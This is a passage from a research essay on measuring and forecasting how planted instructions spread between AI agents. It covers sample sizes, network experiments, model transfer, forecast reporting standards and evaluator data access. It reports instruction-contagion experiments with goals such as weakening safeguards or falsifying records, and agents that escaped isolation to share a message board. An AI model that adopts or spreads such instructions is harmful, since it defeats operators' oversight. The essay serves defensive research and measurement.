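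These numbers are minimums, because the formula treats cases as independent. In 10 of the 12 runs, one starting document and its descendants accounted for more than half of all infected assistants, so the chance success of one document can shape a whole run. But far fewer cases are needed when R is well away from 1. If R is 0.5, a margin of 0.3 is enough to show that it is below 1, which takes about 21 traced cases under Poisson spreading and 88 at a k of 0.16.

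The probability of adoption per exposure, p, needs to be estimated from its own sample. Measuring a p of 0.5 to within 0.05 takes 384 exposures, but measuring a p of 0.01 with the same relative precision takes about 38,000. Exposures to the same message are also not independent. If 20 identical agents read each message and the correlation between their responses is 0.3, the first measurement takes about 2,600 exposures instead of 384.

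When a failure never occurs in a test, researchers can only put an upper bound on its rate. If the true rate is q, the chance of 20 clean runs is (1 − q)^20, which falls to 5% when q is 13.9%. This is why Wu and colleagues warn that the true rate could still be as high as 14% after 20 runs without harm. Lowering the bound to 1% takes 299 clean runs, and lowering it to 1 in 100,000 takes about 300,000.

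### Changing one thing at a time

Once researchers can measure R, they can test the assumptions behind it by changing one feature of a population and keeping the rest fixed. Niu, Shu and Zhao (2026) varied the contact network in *Reliability-Contagion Feasibility in LLM Multi-Agent Networks*. Six copies of grok-4.3 answered two-choice questions about fictional facts, and the researchers gave one copy a false answer to pass on. They ran each of 36 tasks on three networks, in which every agent was linked to two, four or five others.

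| Links per agent | Neighbours misled by the first agent | Share of exposed neighbours misled |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.667 | 33% |
| 4 | 1.333 | 33% |
| 5 | 1.667 | 33% |

All of the increase came from contacts and none from adoption, but the design almost guaranteed this. Each agent saw a stated reliability for its own source and another for the false report, and the false report had the higher number for only two of the six agents. The model followed the stated numbers in all 420 decisions, so adoption stayed at a third. Niu and colleagues therefore call it a test of instruction-following. The experiment shows how to isolate c, but natural messages don't come with stated reliabilities.

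They also identify a possible source of error for anyone who repeats the experiment. Adding links raises R if every link carries the same amount of communication, but in their model R stays the same if each sender divides a fixed amount among its recipients, because each link gets weaker. Researchers therefore have to hold either the amount per link or the amount per sender constant, and report which. A good next test would keep the number of messages constant and compare closed teams, random partners and a central hub, for which the formulas for unequal contacts give different predictions.

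A single outbreak will rarely settle such a comparison. In simulations with 32 agents, Niu and colleagues counted an outbreak when at least seven agents came to spread the false claim. With an R of 1.20, this happened in about 20% of runs, so three runs would have a 52% chance of producing no outbreak.

Mixing model families tests the assumption that agents are identical. Suppose each compromised agent reaches four others once, and researchers have measured these adoption probabilities:

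| Sender | Family A adopts | Family B adopts |
|---|---|---|
| Family A | 0.40 | 0.05 |
| Family B | 0.10 | 0.05 |

In a population made up only of A, R0 is 1.6. In an evenly mixed population, each agent reaches two agents of each family, and the next-generation matrix gives an R0 of 0.83. Averaging the four transmission probabilities would instead give 0.6. Distinguishing 0.83 from 0.6 requires a margin of error of about 0.1, which means tracing more than 300 cases even if the number of new cases each one causes follows a Poisson distribution.

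To test the effect of operators, researchers could randomly assign populations of agents to no cleanup, cleanup at a fixed rate, or cleanup that starts when staff notice something wrong. A fixed-rate model should do well in the first two and increasingly badly in the third. Wu and colleagues suggest a similar comparison for defences, with populations that get safety training, isolation, both or neither. Another group with the same tasks but no contact between agents would show how many cases come from common-cause failure.

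Simulated staff are a poor guide to real ones, so companies would also need to run drills. An operator could plant a harmless instruction, such as adding a set phrase to every report, and time how long people take to find and remove it. The drill would measure g and contacts in a real workplace, but it would probably overstate p, because harmless goals seem to spread more easily than dangerous ones.

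### Whether a rate carries over

*Share-Borne AI Virus* reports a repeat of its main experiment using only goals that would damage security, such as weakening a safeguard or falsifying a record. The share of runs that reached a fourth hop fell from 24% to 8% with GPT-5.6 Luna and from 44% to 11% with Kimi-K2.6. With GPT-OSS-120B, the share of infected assistants hardly changed (85% and 83%). The ranking of the four models stayed the same, so it carried over better than the rates did.

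The software around a model can also affect p. DeepSeek-V4-Pro responded differently to the same instruction depending on which company's servers ran it. Wu and colleagues kept results separate when agents received another agent's planned action in a different format, since the format may change its influence. A harness, the software that gives a model its tools and memory, can change what an agent reads and where that information is saved. A value of p therefore applies to a particular combination of model version, instruction and harness.

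Attackers make the problem worse because they keep searching for instructions that work. During the search on GPT-5.6 Luna, the share of runs that reached a second assistant stayed near zero for a long time before rising. Anyone who measured p then would have concluded the model was almost immune. The researchers stopped a similar search on Grok 4.6 to save money, when about 20% of runs reached a second assistant, and they warn against treating that figure as evidence of immunity.

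Researchers can test transfer by rerunning a standard set of exposures on each new model version and harness. They would estimate p from all versions but one, predict p for the version left out, and compare that prediction with the rule that a new version behaves like the last. Detecting a drop in p from 0.5 to 0.4 with 80% probability takes about 390 exposures per version. Part of the set should stay secret and change regularly, since a vendor could otherwise train a model to resist those particular instructions.

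It would also help to know what makes an agent continue unsafe work. Wu and colleagues propose giving agents every combination of another agent's observations, reasoning and pending action. If the pending action mattered most, researchers could predict that a harness that removed it would lower p before testing the harness.

### Predicting populations nobody has seen

To test the whole model, researchers should fit it to some populations and use it to predict the spread in others. They should hold out whole populations rather than individual agents, because agents in the same run share documents and are exposed to the same chance events. *Share-Borne AI Virus* developed its instructions on 12 groups and tested them on 36 others. The instructions worked in the new groups, but the paper did not predict how many assistants each group would lose.

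The closest the researchers came to such a prediction was to extrapolate the survival of chains from groups of up to 12 assistants. They found the longer chains among 30 assistants consistent with that extrapolation. At the rate measured for GPT-5.6 Luna, a chain that has made its first hop has a 9% chance of reaching its eighth, and one of the three larger runs with that model reached an eighth hop. But those runs had three starting documents and more time, so a long chain was more likely anyway. A proper test would require stating the expected number of cases and a range for each larger group before running it.

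Forecasters should then compare their errors with those of simple baselines, using scores that penalise both misses and needlessly wide ranges. Suppose five agents are compromised at step 10 and ten at step 20. For step 30, a no-change forecast gives 10, a linear one 15 and an exponential one 20. If the actual number is 15, a contagion model that forecast 17 would be more accurate than the no-change and exponential baselines but less accurate than the linear one. Growth among the 30 assistants was roughly linear, so a contagion model of their spread should be compared with the linear baseline in particular.

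A fourth baseline would be even harder to beat. It would use only the work schedule and assume that every assistant becomes infected when its first task comes up, because most infected assistants there caught the instruction during or soon after their first task. A contagion model that predicts no better than this baseline has not been shown to capture contagion.

### Reporting rules and a forecast archive

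EPIFORGE is a checklist for publishing epidemic forecasts. Pollett, Johansson and colleagues drew it up with a panel of 46 modellers and users of models, and published it in *Recommended reporting items for epidemic forecasting and prediction research* (2021). Its 19 items cover what a forecaster should report, not how to forecast. The table applies some of them to agents.

| EPIFORGE item | What a forecaster of agent failure would report |
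|---|---|
| Forecast or other prediction | Whether the figure is a forecast or holds only if, say, operators do nothing |
| Target | The number of agents in a named fleet that meet a stated case definition at a stated time |
| Timing | Whether the forecast came before or after the outcome was known |
| Data and code | Logs and code, or the reason for withholding them |
| Comparison | The error of simple baselines on the same outbreaks |
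| Horizon | How far ahead, in hours and in generations, and why |
| Uncertainty | A range that includes doubt about c, p, g and k |
| Time-stamped version | A dated copy that nobody can alter later |
| Generalisability | The model versions and harnesses to which the forecast should apply |

The OpenClaw projection would fail the item on horizon because its cycles are undefined. Reviewers could also use such a list to grade papers. *A systematic review of the data, methods and environmental covariates*, which covers maps of mosquito-borne disease risk, turned EPIFORGE into nine criteria worth up to two points each. A high score would mean that a forecast is well reported, but the forecast could still be inaccurate.

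A shared archive would make the forecasts comparable, as the COVID-19 Forecast Hub did for forecasts of deaths and cases. Every team would forecast the same targets in the same format by the same deadline, and the archive would add the baselines automatically. It would keep forecasts that failed. Teams would also have to submit forecasts in quiet weeks, so that constant warnings counted against them. A company that could not yet reveal a forecast could publish a cryptographic fingerprint of the file. When the company later released the file, anyone could use the fingerprint to confirm that the file had not changed.

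### Who holds the data

Most of the logs needed for this belong to AI companies and the businesses that run agents. In late 2026, two of the companies began to let outsiders see more. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced employee-like access for a team from METR. A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* said that Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce would work inside the company.

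On-site access matters for validating a model of spread because tests of a finished AI model can measure p but reveal little about contacts or cleanup inside a company. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development.

But the new arrangements are limited. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six people will spend four months at OpenAI examining whether models try to subvert their own alignment or that of their successors. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of the company's internal alignment evaluations. Neither team aims to measure spread between agents, although both might find useful records. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program;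 researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that the pilot appears much more restrictive than the "employee level" access OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised.

Even evaluators who see the data may be unable to publish it. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the confidential details could help rival developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions and disclose whether they depended on redacted material. Apollo Research likewise has the right to explain publicly the limits of its work at OpenAI.

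This kind of secrecy hinders forecasting less than it hinders many other fields, because scoring a forecast requires only the forecast and the outcome. Outside teams could submit forecasts to an archive while an evaluator inside the company counted the cases and published the scores. The company would have to disclose some facts about its agents, such as how many there are and how often they exchange files, but not their messages.

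Incident reports required by EU law are another, limited source of data. The AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, the law's term for the most capable models, to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office. A serious incident involves harm such as death, serious damage to property or the disruption of critical infrastructure. An instruction that reached three agents and died out would rarely qualify, and the thousands of exposures that led to no spread wouldn't either. The reports would therefore include the largest outbreaks but not the failed transmissions needed to estimate p or k. Authorities must also protect confidential information in the reports, so forecasters might never see the details.

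Safety limits what researchers can share and test. An instruction that spreads well is dangerous, so they should publish the rates they measure but share the wording only with people who need it to check the work. Test populations also need real isolation. In July 2026, about 1,200 agents that OpenAI meant to work separately found a shared message board. Researchers could check the isolation beforehand with the marker test from Wu and colleagues' audit.

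### Whether rare catastrophes can be tested

A sceptic could still object that the outbreak people fear most has never happened, so nobody can score a forecast of it. Matsuoka studied a scenario in which a dormant instruction triggers destruction across many systems at once, and found no public record of the full sequence up to 5 August 2026. He grades the evidence for each step of an attack, from hypotheses through laboratory demonstrations to confirmed incidents, and does not treat evidence for separate steps as evidence that the whole sequence has occurred.

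The objection is right about the catastrophe itself, but much of a forecast concerns what happens before it. If researchers knew c, p and g each to within a factor of two, and the errors were independent, R0 would be uncertain by a factor of about 3.3 either way. An estimate of 4 would then mean an R0 of at least 1.2, which is enough to expect growth, but an estimate of 2 would not show whether R0 is above 1. The OpenClaw projection is weaker because nobody has measured c in real use.

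Small outbreaks can also help predict large ones. With an R of 0.8, 45% of cases infect nobody under Poisson spreading, compared with 75% at a k of 0.16. A hundred traced introductions would be enough to tell these apart, and k strongly affects the chance that one case starts a large outbreak. Researchers could then predict the spread in populations of 100, 300 and 1,000 agents in turn, making each prediction before the run. A failed prediction would show roughly the population size at which the model stops predicting well.

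Some effects will still appear only at full scale. The Slammer worm followed its growth curve until it ran out of bandwidth, and a vendor may respond to 10,000 compromised agents in a way it never would to 100. A model's results are projections for any outbreak larger than those forecasters have tested it on, even if it did well on smaller ones.

The table sets out which claims each level of evidence permits.

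| Evidence | Claims it permits | Claims it does not permit |
|---|---|---|
| Equations with assumed inputs | What would happen if the inputs were right | How likely that is |
| Counts of affected agents after an incident | The failure can happen and reached at least this many agents | It passed from agent to agent, or did so at a certain rate |
| Adoption after single exposures | How often one model version adopts the tested instructions in one harness | Whether an outbreak would grow |
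| Traced outbreaks in test populations | R and k in those populations, with margins of error | Speed or size in a real deployment |
| Advance predictions of unseen test populations that beat the baselines | Forecasts for similar populations, as far ahead as tested | Forecasts for new model versions or much larger populations |
| Contacts, cleanup and small outbreaks logged in one deployment | Whether a new case there is likely to spread, and how fast at first | The final size of a large outbreak |
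| Repeated, scored forecasts across deployments and model versions | Short-range forecasts for a new deployment, with a known typical error | The date or size of a catastrophe larger than any tested outbreak |
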